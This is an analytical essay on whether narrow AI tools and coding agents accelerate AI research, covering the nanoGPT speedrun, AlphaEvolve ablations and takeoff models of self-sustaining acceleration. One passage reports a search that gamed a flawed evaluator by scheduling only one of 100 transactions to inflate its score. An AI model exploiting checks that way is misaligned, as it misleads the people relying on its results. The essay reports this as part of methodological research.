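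How often such an agent succeeds depends heavily on the program. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, tried a variant of autoresearch on other software, and Willison reports 93 saved changes from about 120 experiments. One change replaced a slow text-search method and cut parsing time by about 12 per cent. That software may have had more easy improvements left than nanochat did.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

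The contest that Karpathy's agent consulted is the nanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the fastest program to reach a fixed level of accuracy holds the record. In April, METR (2026) classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

The best-known human contribution is Muon, a new optimiser that cut training time by 21 per cent in October 2024. Developers have since used it to train very large models such as Kimi K2. Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that two of these cut the time by about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent. One replaced slow loops with faster library calls, and the other merged two operations on the chip.

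Comparing 21 per cent with 1 per cent exaggerates the difference between people and agents, because Muon was only the third record, when the program still had a lot of room for improvement. In METR's later figures, training time fell by 57 per cent from around record 19 to record 82, or about 1.3 per cent a record. The AI-assisted records are close to that average. METR also warns that four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. One agent even found a setting that the compiled code had been ignoring for months without anyone noticing.

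Shallow and moderate changes also produced much of the speed-up. By METR's classification, which one researcher made with the help of an AI agent, they made training about 21 times as fast, while all the changes together made it 31 times as fast. Since speed-ups multiply, the deeper ideas contributed a factor of about 1.5. An agent that could find only the shallow and moderate changes might therefore have sped up the original program a great deal, although some of those changes adjust or build on deeper ones.

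### What agents and people get for their money

In July, METR (2026) measured how much people and agents have to spend to speed up the program. It used interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates to put the human cost at about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1 per cent speedup. This cost stayed roughly constant as the training time halved from 3 minutes to 1.5. The contributors said that good ideas had become harder to find but that their own tools and intuition had improved. The gains from human work on this program therefore show no sign of running out yet, though METR doubts that the cost would stay constant over a wider range.

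METR then gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 to improve record 78. Repeated checks showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1 per cent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. The contest's maintainer thought roughly half of GPT-5.5's speed-up and 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's was good enough to add to the project. He called most of the agents' work "fiddling with knobs", though he liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading the training data.

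METR used these results to calculate an "expenditure horizon" for each AI model, the budget at which the agent and people would achieve equal gains. In the worked example above, the horizon is about 0.44 units, at which either would have found 36 of the 100 improvements. On the speedrun, it was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8, compared with about $250,000 for all the human work since the contest began.

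These horizons are very rough. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120 if a 1 per cent gain cost people $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. METR also counted the cost of the agents' experiments, which made up 70 to 90 per cent of the total for most runs, but left out what people spent on computing. The two contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing across all their records, so including that spending would not raise the human cost much. A less wasteful setup could make the agents considerably cheaper, although METR expects that it would not help them find much more.

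METR describes the agents' progress as L-shaped, with quick early gains and then a plateau, as the apple-picking model predicts. But it reports that newer models kept gaining a similar amount each time their spending doubled, into the thousands of dollars. Such a curve has no fixed ceiling, though each gain costs more than the last. With total gains of only 1 or 1.5 per cent, it is hard to tell the two shapes apart.

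### Newer models and longer runs

Results from the middle of 2026 weaken the claim that agents stall quickly. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work on a different track of the contest, which counts training steps instead of time. Contestants may change only the optimiser, its settings and the network's starting weights. Two agents, running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, together made about 10,000 training runs and cut the count to 2,930 steps, beating a human record of 2,990.

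The researchers stepped in about 100 times, and the agents needed new human records to keep improving. When the agents had to use only ideas that passed a novelty check, they could not improve the baseline.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a larger test on the same track in August, with 18 AI models and no internet access. Each agent started from a program that needed 3,290 steps and tried to get as close as it could to the latest record claim of 2,600. These are the results for five of the models:

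| AI model | Steps after one day | Best result | Length of run (days) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |

Fable 5 saved 280 steps on its first day and another 284 over the rest of its run, nearly eight days. Its progress slowed a great deal but did not stop. Prime Intellect extended only the promising runs, so the final column partly reflects how long each agent worked. However, the newer Claude models were already ahead after one day.

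The better agents also went back to ideas that had failed. Opus 5 retuned a setting after other parts of the program had changed, and this time the retuning produced a new best result. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that made the program worse separately but better together. The apple-picking model doesn't account for this because it treats every improvement as independent, while in a real program one improvement can make another possible.

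None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and even Fable 5 fell short of the record. The test therefore measures how well agents can catch up with people, which is easier than overtaking them. Using fewer steps may not save time, because a more elaborate optimiser can make each step slower.

The company Recursive has beaten the human record on the main track. In June, according to Wang (2026), its AI system cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, a 3 per cent gain and more than double the average for recent records. BestHub's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* reports a much larger gain on a task with a fixed training budget, equivalent to making training 1.3 times as fast. That would save 23 per cent of the time, about as much as Muon did. The gain came from giving the network a memory for short sequences of text, similar to a design the Chinese company DeepSeek had already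 published. Both results come from Recursive itself, and the larger one is hard to compare with Muon because the two programs started from different points. But the larger gain came from a change of architecture, which shows that agents are no longer confined to adjusting constants.

### Growth spurts and ceilings

Gains could also fade for a different reason, even if agents never ran out of ideas. In their September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes, only one of which AI helps to improve. If the compute costs of the two processes add up, overall efficiency *A* depends on their separate efficiencies as follows:

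1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

Suppose both start at 1, so that each process costs one unit of compute, and AI repeatedly doubles *A*₂ while *A*₁ stays the same.

| *A*₂ | Total cost | *A* | Overall gain from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | – |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 8 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 11% |
| 16 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 6% |

However good the second process becomes, *A* can never exceed 1, twice its starting value. This is Amdahl's law again, but here it also weakens the feedback loop. As the second process becomes a smaller part of the total cost, each improvement to it does less for the AI making them. Progress may speed up for a while and then slow down, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. After that, overall efficiency rises only as fast as people can improve the other process, unless AI learns to improve that one too.

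Some programs also have a limit on how fast they can run. A kernel that runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can at most become twice as fast. The attention operation that OpenAI tuned on its Jalapeño chip became about 287 times as fast, but it can now gain only another 12 per cent before it reaches its limit. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve a lot.

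A ceiling applies to a particular calculation on a particular chip. Researchers can get around it by finding a method that needs less calculation, as people often have in the speedrun. Finding such a method takes a different kind of search from speeding up a fixed operation, and the results are usually harder to check on large models.

Cunningham and colleagues count the apple-picking model's quickly diminishing returns among the best evidence against an acceleration, though they say the pattern has mostly been observed informally. Tom Cunningham also led the apple-picking paper, so this is not independent support.

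### Where new gains could come from

The most obvious reply is that each new AI model can reach improvements that the last one couldn't. In the worked example, suppose a second agent is as fast as the first but can reach 60 of the original 100 improvements instead of 40. If it starts where the first one stopped, it finds another 25 before people become the better choice. A third agent that can reach 80 finds 25 more. A regular supply of better agents can therefore produce regular gains, even if each agent soon stalls. But new AI models also improve because of more compute and human research, so a series of gains doesn't show that the tools are sustaining their own progress.

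Each new chip also gives these tools more code to optimise. Suppose a company gets a new chip every two years and its first kernels run at half the chip's limit. If engineers take a year to raise this steadily to 80 per cent, the average over the two years is 72.5 per cent. A tool that did the same work in a month would raise the average to 79.4 per cent, so the company would get 9.5 per cent more useful work from its chips. It would keep this advantage with every new generation, but its compute would not grow any faster from one generation to the next.

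Human discoveries could do more for the long-run rate, because they give agents something new to improve. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge this possibility but leave it out of their model. Muon gave the speedrun a new set of constants to tune, and both Karpathy's and Prime Intellect's agents made further progress after seeing what people had found. Suppose people's discoveries make training 20 per cent more efficient each year, and agents then add 5 per cent by tuning them. Efficiency would rise by 26 per cent a year instead of 20 for as long as people kept making discoveries, but the rate itself would not keep increasing. The benefit would be smaller if people would have done the same tuning anyway.

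### Telling repeated jumps from a faster rate

A graph of overall progress is a poor way to tell these cases apart. If a new AI model arrives every four months and each adds a one-off gain of 5 per cent, the gains compound to about 16 per cent a year. With slightly irregular releases, this will look much like steady growth. Cunningham and Shetty expect real progress to look smooth for this reason, and because developers keep improving the software around their agents.

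A company could distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting increase in the rate of progress by freezing one AI agent and having its researchers use it for a year, with staff and compute held constant. Progress should stay faster all year if the agent raises the rate, but soon fall back to the rate people achieved without it if the agent brings only a jump. The company could also give the frozen agent each new human discovery and measure how much the agent adds to it. Similar gains from one discovery after another would be good evidence that the agent makes human research permanently more productive.

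To find out whether the jumps are getting larger, researchers would have to start successive AI models from the same program, with the same budget. They should report the gains at each level of spending. In a separate note on measuring AI ability, METR (2026) explains that a single score is enough if extra spending hardly changes it, but not if returns to spending remain high. If each new AI model did produce a larger jump, researchers would still need to check how much compute was used to train it, since the newest model may have had far more.

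The speedrun is a useful baseline because METR has estimated what a 1 per cent gain costs people. If AI assistance has raised the rate of progress, that cost should fall and stay down while contributors use the same AI model. But the contest is becoming harder to use for such tests. Its recent records include work by agents, which leaves less for the next agent to find, and newer AI models may have been trained on the winning programs. METR found signs of this when it started some agents from record 12. A better test would use a problem that is new to agents but that people have long worked on in private. AI companies have many such problems in their own training code.

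## Whether specialised tools still come before general research automation

The agents in the speedrun can take on almost any programming job, whereas AlphaChip can only lay out chips. This difference matters for the prediction that narrow tools will speed up AI before general research automation arrives, because a narrow gain that depends on a general model cannot come before that model.

### From one trained task to a general model

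Google trained AlphaChip on chip blocks, and DeepMind built AlphaTensor only to find ways of multiplying matrices. Three years later, AlphaEvolve used general language models to work on AlphaTensor's problem and improved on its results. Users can choose the language models in the commercial version, and Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* explains how to name several and set the share of suggestions each one makes.

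The quality of the general model also matters more than it used to. Google DeepMind found that using larger language models did not improve the results of FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's 2023 predecessor. AlphaEvolve does benefit from better models.

### Removing parts of AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind ran an ablation on AlphaEvolve, removing its parts one at a time to find out what each contributes. The tests used two problems, finding matrix multiplication schemes and fitting as many equal-sized balls as possible around a central one.

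| Part removed | What the reduced version did | Problems tested |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the model the same starting program every time | Both |
| Context | Left background on the problem out of the prompt | Both |
| Stronger model | Used a single small model | Matrices only |
| Prompt improvement | Stopped the model from revising its own instructions | Matrices only |
| Whole-file editing | Let the model change only one function | Matrices only |

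Google DeepMind reports that removing any one part made results significantly worse, on average over three runs. It plots the drops on a combined score, which doesn't show how many multiplications were saved or balls added. Because it removed only one part at a time, the tests also don't show whether a strong model would still need such an elaborate search.

According to Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration*, every prompt includes the user's background material, so people supply part of the context. An AlphaEvolve result therefore draws on a general model, a search method and an expert's knowledge, and the ablations suggest it needs all three.

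### Evolution against simpler search

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares code evolution with two much simpler methods. Random sampling asks a language model for many separate programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling asks for a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran, regardless of their scores, and asks for another batch.

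AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so the comparison used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system. Each method had a $20 budget for each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six, and random sampling did so on four. These are the results for four of the problems, where higher scores are better. AlphaEvolve's scores come from Google DeepMind, which probably spent much more.

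| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls around a central ball in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Total radius of circles packed in a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Points placed to avoid small triangles | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |

Both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming contest problems, with 50 programs per method. Two of the three researchers had worked at Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. But they could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run for each mathematical problem. They also gave the simple methods the strongest Gemini model for every attempt, while ShinkaEvolve divided its budget among three models, so the better model may explain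 part of the simple methods' success.

How people set up a problem made a larger difference than which search method they used. For one inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all three tested methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers restated the problem so that the search covered more functions, all three methods reached 0.3482. ShinkaEvolve also found the best known circle packing in all three runs when the prompt included an expert's advice, but in only one of three runs without it.

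These results seem to contradict Google DeepMind's finding that evolution matters. However, the version of AlphaEvolve without evolution did not show the model its earlier programs, whereas sequential sampling does. Building on earlier attempts may therefore be important, and a sophisticated rule for choosing them much less so.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) supports the first part of this explanation. Its researchers used a small Claude model to write programs that allocate a mobile network's capacity, and allowed each method 64 suggestions. Prompting alone gained little after the first few attempts, while evolution kept improving. *CodeEvolve* (2025) is evidence that the details of the search can matter too. Its new system beat ShinkaEvolve and another open-source rival on six of nine problems at equal budgets, although the system's developers ran the comparison.

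All such rankings may depend on how many times each method is run. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 suggestions per run. On a task about moving data cheaply between cloud data centres, EvoX ranked last on a typical single run but first on the best of its 40 runs. Much of this research compares methods using only one run, so it may be wrong about which method is best.

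More runs also gave the search more chances to find faults in the evaluator. In one scheduling task, a program scored over four times as high as any earlier result by scheduling only one of the 100 transactions. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not whether any were missing.

### What the search changes in a program

A higher score may come from a new idea or just from better settings. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four evolutionary systems on mathematical and programming problems. A language model labelled every change, and a human check of 200 labels largely agreed with it.

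The systems most often adjusted constants, although changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise the score. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines a system added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier.

The researchers then took unfinished programs from the mathematical runs and tuned their constants with Bayesian optimisation, a conventional method that uses the results of past trials to choose the next. After 24 trials, 13 of the 15 programs they compared with the full run's best score had matched or beaten it. The language model had already given the unfinished programs a good structure, and a much older kind of narrow tool could tune the constants.

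They also went back to 36 moments when a run reached a new best score, and gave a language model the prompt from each one ten times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but it typically recovered about three-quarters of the score with a different one. Luck may play a part in a particular discovery, but much of the gain comes from what the model can do with that prompt.

### How Anthropic measures its general agents

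Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company gives to each new Claude model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

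Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. It doesn't report how long Claude took, or how much further a person would get in a week. It also warns that the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and does not represent a speed-up in real-world training. The rise from 3 to 52 on the same task is good evidence that general models have become much better at this kind of optimisation, although Anthropic chose the task and ran the test itself.

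Another of its experiments covered a whole research project. The question was whether a weak AI model could supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic measured success as

gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is the weak model's own score and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If these were 60 and 80, recovering half the gap would mean a score of 70. Two researchers recovered 23 per cent in about a week. Claude agents recovered 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute.

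The agents thought of and ran every experiment themselves, which goes well beyond tuning a kernel. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' success under those rules carried over only partly to full-scale models.

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement when there is no fixed score. It found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, and had various models suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it favoured the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The models may be getting better at avoiding mistakes, but this is weak evidence that they can direct research.

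Measures of everyday work are broader but harder to interpret. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. At OpenAI, according to Willison (2026), the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. That spending shows heavy use of the agents but doesn't measure how much they speed up research.

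In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from level 0 (no AI involved) to level 5 (no human involved). At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above.

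Claude did not reach level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that level 5 requires an AI to notice a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without a person. The index is a prototype that Anthropic built from internal records such as Slack messages. Outsiders cannot yet check it, although Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its data. The share of work Claude leads also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research, since Claude may lead tasks that were never holding the research up.

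### A brief stage, or gains that are still narrow

One reading of this evidence is that narrow tools were a brief stage and general systems have now taken over their work. This reading fits programming well. AlphaEvolve is built around a general model, simple prompting can sometimes match its elaborate search, and Amazon's record-setting kernels came from ordinary Claude sessions working together. A company that wants faster code may no longer need to build a separate AI system.

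This reading fits chip layout less well. No result described so far shows a general model placing blocks better than Cadence's software, and Ricursive's founders expect language models to need specialised optimisers for such work. OpenAI's models helped write the logic for Jalapeño, but the team still relied on conventional design software. General agents may operate these tools rather than replace them.

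The other reading is that general models still do best where an evaluator exists, so their gains remain narrow. Anthropic's clearest successes came on tasks with fixed scores, and the company acknowledges that Claude is still much weaker at choosing goals. AlphaEvolve has similar limits. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 11 mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments in three months as they revised their questions and interpreted the results.

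However, people no longer have to write every evaluator. In that study, an assistant drafted the starting program and the evaluator from an ordinary description of the problem, though its first drafts were sometimes wrong. If AI learns to write evaluators that experts can trust, it could turn many vague research problems into ones that a machine can search. Narrow tools might then quickly achieve more, even without a better search method.

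Both readings can be right, because which system does the work is a separate question from what work it can do. Anthropic argues that limits on what work AI can do may matter less than they seem. It describes most AI progress as incremental, with researchers scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal while people still choose the direction. But Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, so human judgement is already slowing some of the work that AI has sped up.

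### Forecasts with two separate stages

AlphaEvolve and coding agents rely on general language models. If those models stopped improving in 2027, these tools would lose one of their main sources of new gains in the same year. A forecast that has narrow tools bringing modest gains for some years before general research automation begins is therefore making a poor assumption if it treats the two as independent for these tools. The assumption is reasonable for a tool like AlphaChip, which doesn't need a language model, so a delay in general automation would leave its gains unchanged.

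The dependence also works in the other direction. A new model that is much better at programming may improve both kernel optimisation and parts of general research within months. Anyone who forecasts a long interval between the two stages would miss this, and might treat a sudden rise in gains from narrow tools as unrelated to the arrival of broader automation.

It is also hard to say when one stage would end and the other begin. Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose from less than 1 per cent to 26 per cent, while the share it did without people stayed at zero in every measured area. A single date for general automation would hide this change. Separate forecasts of how much research work has a reliable evaluator, and how much of the rest AI can do under light supervision, would be more informative.

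Researchers could measure how closely the stages are linked by running the same search tool with several generations of language model, on the same problems and at the same cost. They could then give each model a research goal without an evaluator and have independent experts judge the results. If scores on the two tests rose together, forecasters should use one trend for both. If only the search-tool scores kept rising, it would make sense to expect a long period of narrow gains before general research automation.

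## How takeoff models should count these gains

Every takeoff model needs a rule for how much AI's help speeds up progress. The published models use quite different rules, and most have no obvious place for a program that lays out chips or tunes a kernel. To include such tools, a modeller has to decide which quantity each gain changes, by how much, and whether the model already counts that gain.

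### Tasks, loops and multipliers

One of the earliest formal models comes from Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. It tracks effective compute, which combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms that use it:

effective compute = software × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson's best guess is that going from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it requires 10,000 times as much effective compute. The median time for this transition in his simulations is about three years.

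In the model, AI speeds up progress by taking over tasks in software and chip research. If it takes over a share *x* of the tasks, people can move to the rest, so research output rises to at least 1/(1 − *x*) times its old level. Many copies of the AI can then do far more of the automated work than people did, which raises output further until the tasks that people still do become the bottleneck. Davidson's best guess is that output can reach at most 1/(1 − *x*)³ times its old level. Automating half the tasks would therefore make research between two and eight times as productive. If kernel tuning is 2 per cent of software research, automating all of it would raise software research output by between 2 and 6 per cent.

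Davidson's model estimates what AI can automate from the size of the largest training run. This suits AlphaEvolve, which runs on a large general model, but not AlphaChip, a small network that Google trained for one job. However, Davidson writes that the fully capable AI in his model could be many narrow systems working together, and that the model fits this reading better than it fits a single general system.

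*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separates three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and other methods. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories.

| Loop | Delay before a gain feeds back | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Narrow tools that belong in it |
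|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months, to train a new model | 50% | Kernel and algorithm search |
| Chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and make enough chips | 65% | Chip layout and circuit design |
| Chip production | Years, to build factories | 80% | None of those described so far |

The chances rise down the table because the estimated returns also rise. Davidson and his co-authors cite an estimate that doubling the thinking work put into software yields 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. For chips, doubling all research inputs has historically yielded about five doublings of computing power per dollar, although doubling thinking work alone would yield fewer. All three chances assume that AI has already automated the whole loop and that nothing like regulation holds it back, so they don't apply to a tool that does one step of chip design.

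The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, measures AI's help with a single number, the progress multiplier, which is the speed of AI research with AI's help divided by its speed without it. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company does in eight months what would otherwise take a year. Extra workers raise research speed less than proportionally, and in the group's recent model a fourfold increase in effective labour only doubles it. According to the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's 2023 model calculates research speed from the share of tasks that AI has automated and the compute available for experiments and for running AI.

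A multiplier is convenient because it covers everything AI does, so a modeller who uses one should not add AlphaEvolve's gains on top. If a company's staff estimate how much faster they work with AI, and AlphaEvolve is among their tools, the estimate already includes its effect.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest model, which covers the whole economy. It combines a technological loop, in which each field of research helps the others, with an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive (faster than exponential) if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simple simulation, if AI fully automates software research and 5 per cent of the work elsewhere, modelled growth becomes infinite within six years.

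*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes a model that gives chip design an unusually large role. They calculate that growth would become explosive if AI automated just 13 per cent of tasks in every sector. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to this as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods, because hardware research has suffered much less from diminishing returns.

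AlphaChip should not be entered in this model as, say, 1 per cent of hardware research automated. The 13 per cent figure is based on the assumptions that tasks only people can do never hold up the others, and that more AI labour on an automated task always raises output. Once a layout program has found a good layout, running a thousand more copies adds almost nothing, and the chip still has to be verified and manufactured. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but argue that growth could still become explosive if AI kept taking over new tasks fast enough, which a tool limited to one task cannot do.

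### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

The September 2026 model by Cunningham and colleagues has the advantage that its main condition contains only three quantities, all of which someone could in principle measure. AI progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ the rate at which it improves, *R* research effort and *C* AI capability. Research effort combines people, experiments and AI labour. If ε(*Y*, *X*) is the percentage by which *Y* rises when *X* rises by 1 per cent, the condition is

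[ε(Ȧ, *R*) / (1 − ε(Ȧ, *A*))] × ε(*R*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and find that a 1 per cent rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The last term is therefore 6.5 in the formula's units.

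The remaining term, the effect of capability on research effort, is almost unknown. They therefore solve for the minimum value needed for progress to accelerate by itself, which is 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each ECI point would have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

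To see how close this is, they use the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview. They assume that AI gave little or no help in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and that Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9 per cent per point, well short of 15 per cent.

Suppose a tool like AlphaEvolve finds a kernel that raises algorithmic efficiency by 1 per cent, and the developer uses it to train a slightly better model. The model scores 0.065 points higher. If each point adds 9 per cent to research effort, effort rises by just under 0.6 per cent. But the easiest improvement has now been made, and with a return to research of 1, keeping up the old pace takes 1 per cent more effort. The better model supplies a little over half of that. If each point added 15 per cent, it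 would supply roughly all of it.

This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates ranging from 2.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at the largest scale, to tenfold a year for all methods together. The next table shows how their result changes with this rate if research effort still triples each year. The last column replaces the fourfold productivity gain with a twofold one, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers.

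| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point | Product of the three terms, 4× gain | Product, 2× gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3× | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5× | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10× | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The condition already holds if we use the highest estimate of algorithmic progress and the staff's own view of their productivity, but both inputs may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and research effort may recently have grown much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months.

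The 9 per cent is also an average over 16 points, and the gain from each new point has probably been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would average 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The calibration is fairly weak evidence that progress isn't yet accelerating by itself, and almost no evidence about next year.

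A single capability score also hides the difference between narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which make AI useful in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues separate the two, and only narrow capabilities appear in their condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate. AI could therefore keep getting better at making training cheaper while its ability to run a business or treat a patient improved only slowly, perhaps for lack of suitable data. They expect a narrow acceleration to reach other tasks that are easy to check, such as much of mathematics and programming, and think it might eventually spread further. A model that counts AlphaEvolve's gains should therefore report algorithmic efficiency separately from what the resulting AI can do. Even the narrow acceleration may be only a temporary growth spurt if AI improves some algorithms but not others.

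### Cheaper AI labour and more capable AI

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by Karthik Tadepalli of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, divides AI's contribution differently, into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Tadepalli finds that, with compute and staff fixed, AI progress can keep accelerating only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

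If only efficiency rises, the company gets more AI labour for the same tasks and soon has to wait for people to do the rest. The resulting limit on research productivity has the same form as Davidson's, with an exponent of about 2.6 instead of 3. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour makes research at most 5.9 times as productive as the human staff alone. When capability rises but efficiency doesn't, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

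Tadepalli then estimates how many times each quantity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if both numbers are above 1. For efficiency, he gets 1.07, with a 95 per cent range from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, which he measures by the limit it sets on research, he gets 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Progress accelerated in 49 per cent of his simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent.

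This is the best argument in the modelling literature for taking narrow tools seriously. They do little to widen the range of research AI can do, but a kernel that makes AI agents cheaper to run directly increases efficiency, which Tadepalli finds is probably the scarcer of the two. With a central estimate so close to 1, a modest but lasting increase in the rate of efficiency gains could decide the outcome. A single faster kernel would not, because his condition depends on how efficiency continues to respond to research.

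His model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers. A kernel that speeds up training doesn't help in his model unless it also speeds up running the finished AI. He also leaves out any shortage of compute for training and experiments, so his 49 per cent is not an overall probability.

### Where each gain enters

The same tool can affect several quantities, so a modeller should enter each gain separately.

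| Gain | Quantity it changes | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A faster training kernel | Algorithmic efficiency | Time saved in training the same model |
| A faster kernel for running AI agents | AI labour available for research | Agent work per chip |
| Machines recovered by a scheduler | Experimental compute, if researchers get the machines | Extra computing time that researchers received |
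| Engineering time saved | Research labour | What the engineers did instead |
| A more efficient chip | Price of compute | Work per dollar or per watt in service |
| A faster chip design process | Date at which the cheaper compute arrives | Months by which the chips entered service earlier |

Takeoff models can easily count one gain twice. When AlphaEvolve's kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, Google could have used the saved chip time for a slightly longer training run, which would have made a better model, or given it to researchers for experiments. A takeoff model that raises both algorithmic efficiency and experimental compute by the full amount counts the same chip time twice.

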